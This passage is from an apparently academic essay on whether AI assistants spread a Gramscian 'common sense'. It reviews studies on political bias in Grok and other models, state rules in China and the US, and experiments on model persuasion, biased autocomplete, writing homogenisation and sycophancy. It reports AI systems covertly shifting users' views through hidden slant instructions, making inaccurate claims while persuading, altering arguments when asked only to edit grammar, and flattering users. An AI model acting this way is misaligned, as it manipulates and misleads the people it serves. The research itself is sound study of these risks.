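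These numbers are weak evidence about defaults, because "name one candidate" demands that the model take a side. The consumer apps refused the question. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point about ChatGPT, and that the lead researcher, Tapan Parikh, later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts. Still, a shared pool of training text can't explain such a large gap between the two models. Some of the gap may come from instructions outside the model. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra words and word fragments that the researchers could neither read nor remove.

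The picture is different again in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative than their Wikipedia counterparts, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. The more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia:

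| Encyclopedia | Rise in conservative lean per unit of the politician's conservatism |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.210 |
| Grokipedia | 0.437 |

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The classifier can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it, so some of the effect may come from fuller descriptions of what politicians believe. Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia gave Republicans extra help in races where Musk's political organisation, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. They found no measurable extra help in those races, where the additional shift was 0.016, with a margin of error that included zero.

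Zuckerman was therefore right that an owner cannot simply order a model to share his opinions, but he overstated how lasting the influence of the training text would be. Musk's company, xAI, seems to have shifted Grok's answers on the partisan questions it cared about within about a year. *The Economist* found in 2026 that Grok was still as liberal as other models on American social issues, although its answers to the World Values Survey were much less secular than theirs. There is no comparable evidence that xAI has changed how Grok answers questions about a job offer or an ageing parent, where Gramsci would have looked for common sense.

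Musk's case has not stopped American conservatives from suspecting the other companies. In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance seemed to exempt the one owner who had been caught doing it. This is fair about Musk but too generous to his competitors. In 2024 Google had to suspend Gemini's pictures of people after its efforts to show diversity produced images such as black soldiers in Nazi uniforms.

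### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

Governments have a power over defaults that companies lack. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The official list of these values includes freedom, equality and patriotism, so a developer could hardly work out from the phrase alone how to answer a question.

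A technical document that Chinese authorities published in 2024 is much more specific. Developers have to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of another set that includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics, and the model's answers have to be acceptable to the authorities. The authorities can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

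The United States has used its purchasing power to influence how models answer. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and cites an image generator that changed the race of the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

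In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors can comply largely through paperwork, such as a description of the model, a policy on acceptable use and a way for users to report bad answers. A vendor that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing its system. These requirements are lighter than China's and don't cover products sold to the public. They could still influence the defaults in those products, because a company that sells to both the government and the public has a reason to avoid maintaining two versions with different political behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias within four months of the order. The timing suggests the order may have influenced them, but both companies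 also had customers complaining about slant.

In both countries the pressure falls on developers. The state doesn't punish a user for rejecting an assistant's career advice. A company can close her account, but that hardly counts as force. Assistants therefore meet the sixth condition, force in reserve, only indirectly. The state can compel the people who organise consent, and it upholds the property and contracts their companies depend on.

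Concessions are also hard to find. Fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's users pay for it, so most people get real help at the company's expense. But free access that later turns into subscriptions or advertising is closer to an introductory offer than to the sacrifices Gramsci had in mind. Agreeing with users is even less of a sacrifice. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT mirrored the views of every kind of user on abortion, while Google's open model Gemma refused to take any position. Timoneda explains such differences as each developer's way of balancing the downsides of answering, agreeing and refusing, which sounds more like an effort to keep customers than a class's effort to win allies.

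Chinese open-weight models complicate the question of who leads. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

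Companies that choose a Chinese model for its price have not consented to Beijing's view of society. The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so an American company can write its own system prompt and retrain the model. The original training may still affect the model's answers, especially on subjects the company didn't think to check, such as Taiwan. Haslett and colleagues' results suggest that users would notice little difference on everyday moral questions. A model made under Chinese rules could therefore give Americans advice, through an American company's app, that mostly reflects what English speakers wrote on the internet.

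### Whose hegemony, if the owners disagree with it?

Gramsci's model has a problem if an assistant's defaults contradict its owner's politics. The model expects a leading group's deputies to spread that group's views, so a group is leading poorly if its deputies keep spreading its opponents' opinions. The landowners of southern Italy had no such long-running complaint that their priests were too radical.

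The problem is clearest for Grok in 2025. It is less clear for the other companies, because the studies measured the models' politics but not the owners'. Someone who has made a fortune in software may favour same-sex marriage, immigration and low taxes, and would object to little in most assistants' answers about the first two.

Defenders of the class-interest account can reply that researchers should measure whether an assistant treats private ownership, wage labour and individual advancement as the natural setting for every problem, rather than measuring its partisan lean. Disputes over abortion or gender do not threaten anyone's ownership of a company. Gramsci gives this reply some support, since he held that a leading group can compromise on a great deal as long as its decisive role in the economy is safe. Socially liberal answers would then be a compromise with almost no effect on the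 owners' economic position.

Buyl and colleagues' study offers some evidence for this reply, as it found roughly the predicted combination. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality and minority groups, and relatively critical of those associated with nationalisation, protectionism and Marxism. However, the comparison was with models from Russia, China and the Arab countries. Many famous Marxists were also dictators, so harsh ratings of them could reflect disapproval of dictatorship rather than of public ownership.

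Models' stated economic opinions mostly count against the reply. In *The Economist*'s tests, other models' answers were further left than Grok's on economics, and some models' answers expressed doubt that the very rich usually deserve their success. Promptfoo found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested. These findings, together with Koch and Posztos's result on America PAC, make it unlikely that assistants simply promote their owners' immediate interests.

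A defender could answer that taxing the rich is a policy within capitalism, and that none of these tests covered the assumptions underneath. That is true, but it leaves the most important claim largely untested. The warehouse worker whose assistant never mentioned a union is an invented example. Researchers would need to collect assistants' real answers to questions about low pay, rent or debt and count how often they suggest acting with other people. Even if assistants usually left this out, that would not show that the owners wanted this, since the omission could come from the training text.

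Gramsci's account does not require anyone to have intended this, however. Croce probably never set out to protect southern landowners, but they benefited anyway. The most defensible Gramscian answer is therefore that the leading group is employers and owners in general, rather than AI companies in particular, because their outlook was already common sense when people wrote the text that assistants learn from. An assistant would be one more institution of civil society that carries this outlook, as schools and newspapers do. It would not need its own concessions or police, because wages, welfare and the courts already fill those roles. Musk's objections to Grok's answers are compatible with this version, since a class can keep its position even when one of its richest members dislikes what his own company's software produces. This version also gives assistants a smaller role than Zuckerman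 does, because most users would have grown up with the same assumptions before they used a chatbot.

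## Whether default answers change what users believe

An assistant's defaults can serve a leading group only if they affect users. Agreement between users and assistants doesn't establish such an effect, because a secular user may have been secular before she opened the app. To test for an effect, researchers randomly assign people to read or discuss different things and compare their opinions afterwards. Few of these experiments test an assistant's default opinions. In most, the researchers first gave the model a slant, and in some they told it to be as persuasive as it could.

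### Two histories, from Wikipedia and from GPT-4o

The experiment closest to everyday use compared an assistant's account of history with Wikipedia's. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities.

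Some participants read Wikipedia's text. Others read a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had asked only to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read summaries that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

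| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one, but both effects were small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. The result is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no statistically significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it had no effect.

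Wikipedia has its own leanings, so the experiment measures the difference between two sources, not their distance from neutrality. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give many similar events a liberal framing, even without the instruction to write as a historian. The results were similar for each event, so a commercial assistant's ordinary account of a general strike seems to have made readers slightly more sympathetic to strikes. This fits poorly with the theory that assistants' defaults express their owners' class interest.

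The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. This limits what the finding implies for Gramsci's common sense, because people may hold unexamined beliefs firmly too. For example, a few paragraphs might not change the warehouse worker's view that pay is a private matter.

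### Talking about policy with ordinary models

Users also ask assistants follow-up questions and argue with them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, without telling the models to persuade anyone. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, such as tax reform or ranked-choice voting, for an average of ten minutes. The rest discussed travel.

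Afterwards, about 44% of the people who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for American political questions and 1.30 points for questions about AI policy. These averages count shifts in either direction, and people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so the figures overstate the models' influence. The shifts were still significantly larger than in the travel group, but modest compared with those in experiments on deliberate persuasion.

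Hewitt and colleagues then compared the shifts with the results of deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the chats too. This suggests that many people were responding to information and arguments that would also have influenced them in a well-run public meeting. Unlike the chats, however, the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together.

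The six models had similar effects despite their different political leanings, which also suggests that the effects came from information rather than slant. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between models. Also, more than half the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and few participants probably had settled views on that.

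### Autocomplete

An assistant can influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. For the others, GPT-3 suggested continuations whenever they paused, which they could accept by pressing tab. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided and 26% of those whose assistant had criticised it.

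Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". The tool makes some opinions easier to write down than others, so nobody has to compose a persuasive message, and the effect could be accidental. In this experiment, however, one hidden instruction at the start was not enough, because GPT-3 went along with the writer's opinion whenever the writer argued for it strongly. The researchers therefore inserted another instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Ordinary assistants also tend to agree with their users, so they would probably influence them less than this tool did.

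Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

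Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. Writing alongside the suggestions therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions shifted. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions, so these users probably started further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more impressive.

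The other experiment used GPT-4, and its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a person who typed "In my view" and saw a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinions changed. People who saw suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while those who wrote unaided did not change their opinions.

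Roughly three quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, more than half of the people whose view the assistant contradicted still thought it was balanced, and only 30% noticed the skew.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less, contrary to what the researchers expected. The result for people told afterwards resembles passive consent, since they kept their new opinions even once they knew the tool was slanted. The test is imperfect because they learned of the slant without hearing the arguments the tool had left out.

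Warnings sometimes work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people had some protection if they got a general warning before a conversation in which a model tried to change their minds. Perhaps people can apply the warning when they see that the model is arguing with them, whereas someone writing an essay is mostly thinking about the next sentence.

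Nobody has established why autocomplete changes opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The suggested arguments may also just be fresh in their minds when they fill in the survey, in which case the effect would probably fade quickly. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not check whether it lasted.

### Chatbots with a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They made the slanted versions by adding hidden instructions to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). Participants discussed obscure topics, including covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary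 marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against illegal trade in wildlife. About 81% began by asking for an explanation of the topic.

The slanted models often moved people toward their slant, even against their party's usual position. On causes that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who talked with the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour as those who talked with the neutral one. On causes that liberals tend to support, the conservative model raised the odds of a larger shift against the cause about fourfold in both parties.

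The liberal model had no extra effect on liberal causes, because the neutral model alone moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues did not expect this result, which is the closest their experiment comes to showing the effect of a default. The neutral model declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political questionnaire, so a model can evidently change people's opinions even if it usually refuses to give its own. But everyone in the experiment used some version of the model, so the facts it provided could have caused the shift by themselves. A person who learns that a law protects wildlife from illegal traders may approve of it wherever she reads about it.

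In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four city services. They showed the model their budget, discussed it and then revised it. The largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget, came when people talked with a model from the other side:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
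| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The slanted and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but they framed the budget differently. The conservative model emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one emphasised equity and the needs of vulnerable residents. This difference makes the budget task more relevant to Gramsci's kind of consent than a test of who wins an argument would be.

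About 54% of the people who talked with a biased model recognised the bias, and their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons.

### What models can do when they try

Experiments on deliberate persuasion give a rough upper limit for the effect of one conversation. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training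 and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

Shu and colleagues' default summaries moved readers by 0.1 points on a scale four points long, or 2.5% of its length. An ordinary summary of an obscure event therefore had about a quarter of the effect of an average attempt at persuasion. The comparison is crude because the topics differed and because people read the summaries but talked with the persuasive models.

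The models were persuasive mainly because they made many checkable claims. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than a point. In the most persuasive conditions, around 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Assistants also supply many facts when they answer ordinary questions, so they may have some of the same persuasive effect even when persuasion isn't the goal.

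A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the effects of short conversations steering people towards more lenient or stricter moral judgments grew over at least two weeks. The steering was deliberate in both cases, and it isn't clear why one effect faded while the other grew.

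Newer models can be more persuasive than political advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the best models of late 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees, talking with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots had an advantage because the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

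Ordinary use probably has much smaller effects than these results show. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI model outside a survey.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that models could persuade people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But across 14,779 participants, they found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. This is a serious problem for using these experiments to test Gramsci's theory, because he thought a person's real outlook was the one she acted on, and nearly all the evidence concerns the outlook people profess.

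### Search engines and stubborn users

The best counter-evidence comes from a British study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It reports that about 13% of eligible voters asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote before the 2024 election. It also reports a series of trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, people researched two topics, such as immigration or climate change, using either a search engine or an unmodified AI model. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount. The people who used AI took about 18 minutes, two minutes less than those who searched.

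After researching a topic with an assistant, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, but the shift was about the same size when they used a search engine. This similarity is compatible with Shu and colleagues' result, because their topics were obscure, their participants read one text instead of choosing among many, and the difference they found was small enough for the British trial to have missed.

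Luettgau and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed, and neither instruction made a difference. This seems to contradict the experiments on deliberate persuasion, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

People with strong views may resist, or even move the other way. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, report such a backfire effect among 336 Americans who discussed defence spending with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for cuts or increases, or stayed neutral. Of the 35 conservatives whose chatbot argued for cuts, 12 moved towards higher spending, but so did 9 of the 35 whose chatbot stayed neutral. A difference of three people is weak evidence of backfire.

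The results for liberals count against it. When the chatbot argued for higher spending, 37% of them moved towards its position, compared with 13% of those who talked with the neutral chatbot. About 11% moved away, slightly fewer than with the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues describe over half of these liberals as resisting, but that is roughly the share who didn't change their answer.

Larger experiments also make a general backfire effect unlikely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, people who initially disagreed with the model moved 15.2 points towards it, more than the average, partly because they started further from its position. There is better evidence for simple resistance. Shu and colleagues found strong evidence that the conservative summaries had no effect on liberals. Democrats in Fisher and colleagues' study did move after talking with a conservative model, so conversation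 may overcome resistance that a short text does not.

### From planted opinions to everyday defaults

These experiments show that a slanted model can change people's reported opinions within minutes, often without their noticing. The evidence that a model's own defaults do this is much weaker. It consists mainly of a small effect from summaries of two obscure events, an unexpected result from a neutral version of GPT-3.5, and shifts in policy discussions that resemble those after a well-run public meeting.

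A planted bias is usually stronger than a default. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people rated 86% of GPT-3's complete suggested sentences as supporting the intended side, whereas an ordinary assistant asked about the death penalty will usually give arguments for and against. But researchers have mostly planted opinions on questions that people know to be controversial. Users may be less alert to the assumptions in advice about a job offer or an ageing parent, which could make those assumptions more influential. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested such advice.

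The most important extrapolation is from one exposure to years of use. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell said the effects were modest but could compound for people who use chatbots frequently. How much they compound depends heavily on how they fade. Suppose a person reads one summary a month, each moves her by 0.1 points, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, her total shift will never exceed 0.17 points. If the remainder is permanent, her total shift will reach about half a point within a year. A follow-up after one month would give the same result in both cases. Later summaries also might not add to the shift at all.

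There is little direct evidence on whether repeated use of AI assistants gradually changes beliefs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with answers written in advance, explicitly leaves the question open. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and each time saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. But few people have a settled opinion about a set of faces, so the result may not apply to beliefs they already hold.

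*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for a month and measured how they behaved in conversation with an AI. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while independent thinking stayed at about 7%. Some of the growing agreement may have been reasonable, because the AI was helping them recognise misinformation.

These experiments all measure changes in belief, but hegemony often works by keeping beliefs as they are. If an assistant's advice about a raise only confirms what the warehouse worker already says about pay, surveys before and after will show no effect, even if the advice made her less likely to question that view. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare her with someone whose assistant suggested talking to colleagues.

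## From individual changes to a shared outlook

An assistant could change a million opinions without creating a shared outlook. Hegemony is a property of a society whose people, across classes and regions, accept much the same direction for social life. Individual changes do not produce such agreement if the assistant moves some users one way and others the opposite way, or if its effects fade within weeks.

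### A model of pull

Suppose a survey scores people's views on some question from 0 to 100. Call a user's view x and the assistant's default m. The pull, L, is the fraction of the distance between them that use of the assistant closes in a given period:

new x = x + L(m − x)

In an example with made-up numbers, half of a population starts at 30 and the other half at 70, the default is 60, and the pull is 0.05 a year. In the first year the lower camp rises by 1.5 points and the upper camp falls by 0.5. Later steps are smaller because less distance remains. After ten years each camp keeps about 60% of its original distance from the default (0.95^10). The camps are then near 42 and 66, and the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 24, although nobody moved more than 1.5 points in any year.

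If this went on for long enough, everyone would end up at 60. That is implausible, because the families, jobs and churches that gave people their views are still there. Suppose they draw each camp back towards its original view, x₀, at a rate of 0.20 a year:

new x = x + 0.05(60 − x) + 0.20(x₀ − x)

The camps now settle at 36 and 68, where the two forces balance, and the gap stays at 32 no matter how long people use the assistant. The final gap depends on the ratio of pull to return. With a pull of 0.01 and a return of 0.04, the camps reach the same positions but take more than five times as long.

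Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, proved a more general version of this result for writing style. Each writer in their model has a preferred style and conforms to a shared AI model to some degree. If everyone conforms by 0.2, every difference between two writers shrinks to 80% of its original size, just as 40 shrinks to 32 above. Writers also tend to conform more than is good for them collectively, because each one gains by being easier to read but ignores that conforming makes other writers less distinctive by comparison. The model covers word choice and sentence patterns, not beliefs.

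People influence each other as well, which can multiply a small effect. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled a social network where an AI edits people's posts before others read them. Everyone keeps some weight on their initial opinion and otherwise averages what their neighbours appear to think, so the AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" to the whole network. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the final shift in average opinion is the tilt that one round of editing adds, multiplied by

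(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − k))

Here s is the weight people give their initial opinion, and k is the share of each opinion that survives editing. When k is 0.95, people who put half the weight on their initial opinion end up with slightly less than the original tilt. If they put a tenth of the weight on it, they end up with about six times the original tilt. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the multiplier reached 8.9.

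These simulations assume the stubbornness, but the tilt has been observed in experiments. Tsirtsis and colleagues told nine models to improve or draft posts while preserving the writer's meaning, and found that the models usually moved the posts in a consistent direction. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to everything in one set of topics except atheism. Since those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, some of the tilt may reflect a general tendency towards positive wording rather than a political bias.

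### Writing that grows more alike

The best evidence of convergence concerns what people write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans for an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of these relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, while essays by people who used the model only for facts or advice were about as varied as the unaided ones.

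Participants chose how much to use the model, so people with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. The essays also do not show what the writers believed. Heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

Another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in various directions, but the models made larger changes, all in roughly the same direction, and produced essays unlike any the students had written. The models could alter the argument even when asked to fix the grammar. One student concluded that America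 was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's version turned this objection into a delay by saying that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that the convergence goes beyond style. In one experiment, Indians who wrote with an AI's help about subjects such as food produced essays more like Americans', with fewer references to local rituals. In another, people using ChatGPT had more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike.

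Their case that reasoning itself is converging is weaker. They point out that children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by habitat and interdependence, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Assistants that always explain things in one way might erode such differences. But this is a worry about the future, and the review notes the lack of studies that follow users over time.

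There is also evidence that style can converge without content. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and others found that the writing became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Real-world changes also seem smaller than those in experiments. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked at the traces that authors' native languages leave in research abstracts. These traces were weaker in recent abstracts than in older ones, but the drop was smaller than when one model rewrote every abstract. Most researchers don't have a model rewrite their whole abstract, so the experiment gives an upper limit on the real-world effect for now.

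The clearest sign of a change in shared standards comes from peer review. Detection software classed 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews' scores were a point higher on average, and their comments focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. If such reviews become common, they will affect what counts as good research, even for scientists who never use an assistant.

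### Feedback loops and retraining

AI can also amplify a bias that it learned from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced how a bias in judging faces passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's answers began without a bias, but by the end they were saying "more sad" 61% of the time. When people took the AI's place, the bias did not grow.

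The amplification depended on how inconsistent the human answers were. When the researchers trained the AI on accurate answers with a tilt of three percentage points toward "more sad", it reproduced exactly that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because that was the best guess available. People's answers to contested moral questions are also inconsistent, so amplification could be strongest there. A small image classifier is very different from a language model, but training a language model on raters' preferences can exaggerate a majority in a similar way.

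Zuckerman fears a larger loop, in which AI-generated text spreads across the internet, the next models learn from it, and the dominant outlook becomes very hard to remove. Deleting text could have the same effect. If a hate-speech filter works poorly in Burmese and removes harmless posts, later models can't learn from them. Sourati and colleagues add that developers deliberately train new models on AI-written text, because paying people to produce training examples is expensive.

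Both works argue about what could happen, and neither measures how far retraining has fixed any particular value in place. Thejaswi and colleagues' theory suggests that the result depends on what people add. When a shared model learns from its users' writing, the common norm moves but the distances between users stay the same. In the example with a yearly return, the default would drift from 60 to 50, midway between the two camps' original views, and the camps would settle at 34 and 66. The gap would still be 32, but users would have corrected the default instead of being locked into it. They can do this only because they keep some attachment to their own views. If everyone copied the model completely, no independent views would remain to correct it, and Zuckerman's fear would be realistic.

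Retraining has evidently not stopped assistants' default values from changing so far, since models' answers have grown more secular and Grok's defaults have changed. It may still have excluded views that were rare to begin with.

### Assistants that follow their users

The model of pull assumes that everyone gets the same default. Sycophancy breaks this assumption, and so does personalisation, in which an assistant adapts to what it has stored or inferred about a user. If each answer lies 80% of the way from the common default to the user's own view, the effective pull falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Ten years of use then narrow the gap from 40 to 36, rather than to 24, without any return. An assistant that went further, giving the lower camp answers at 20 and the upper camp answers at 80, would widen the gap to 48.

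There is good evidence that assistants often behave this way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people judging the same situation do. In a live-conversation experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), people who talked with a sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more likely to want to use it again, so a company that tries to please its users has little reason to make its assistant disagree with them.

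In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations that could leave users less in charge of their own beliefs and values. One criterion, "reality distortion", includes agreeing with a user's conspiracy theory, which moves people's views further apart. Another, "value judgment distortion", includes telling users what they should care about instead of helping them work it out, which could bring people's views closer together if the assistant gives everyone the same verdict. According to Ghosh and colleagues, users rated conversations with moderate or high potential for disempowerment above ordinary ones. Advice that didn't mention a union would probably meet neither criterion, since it contains no false claim or moral verdict.

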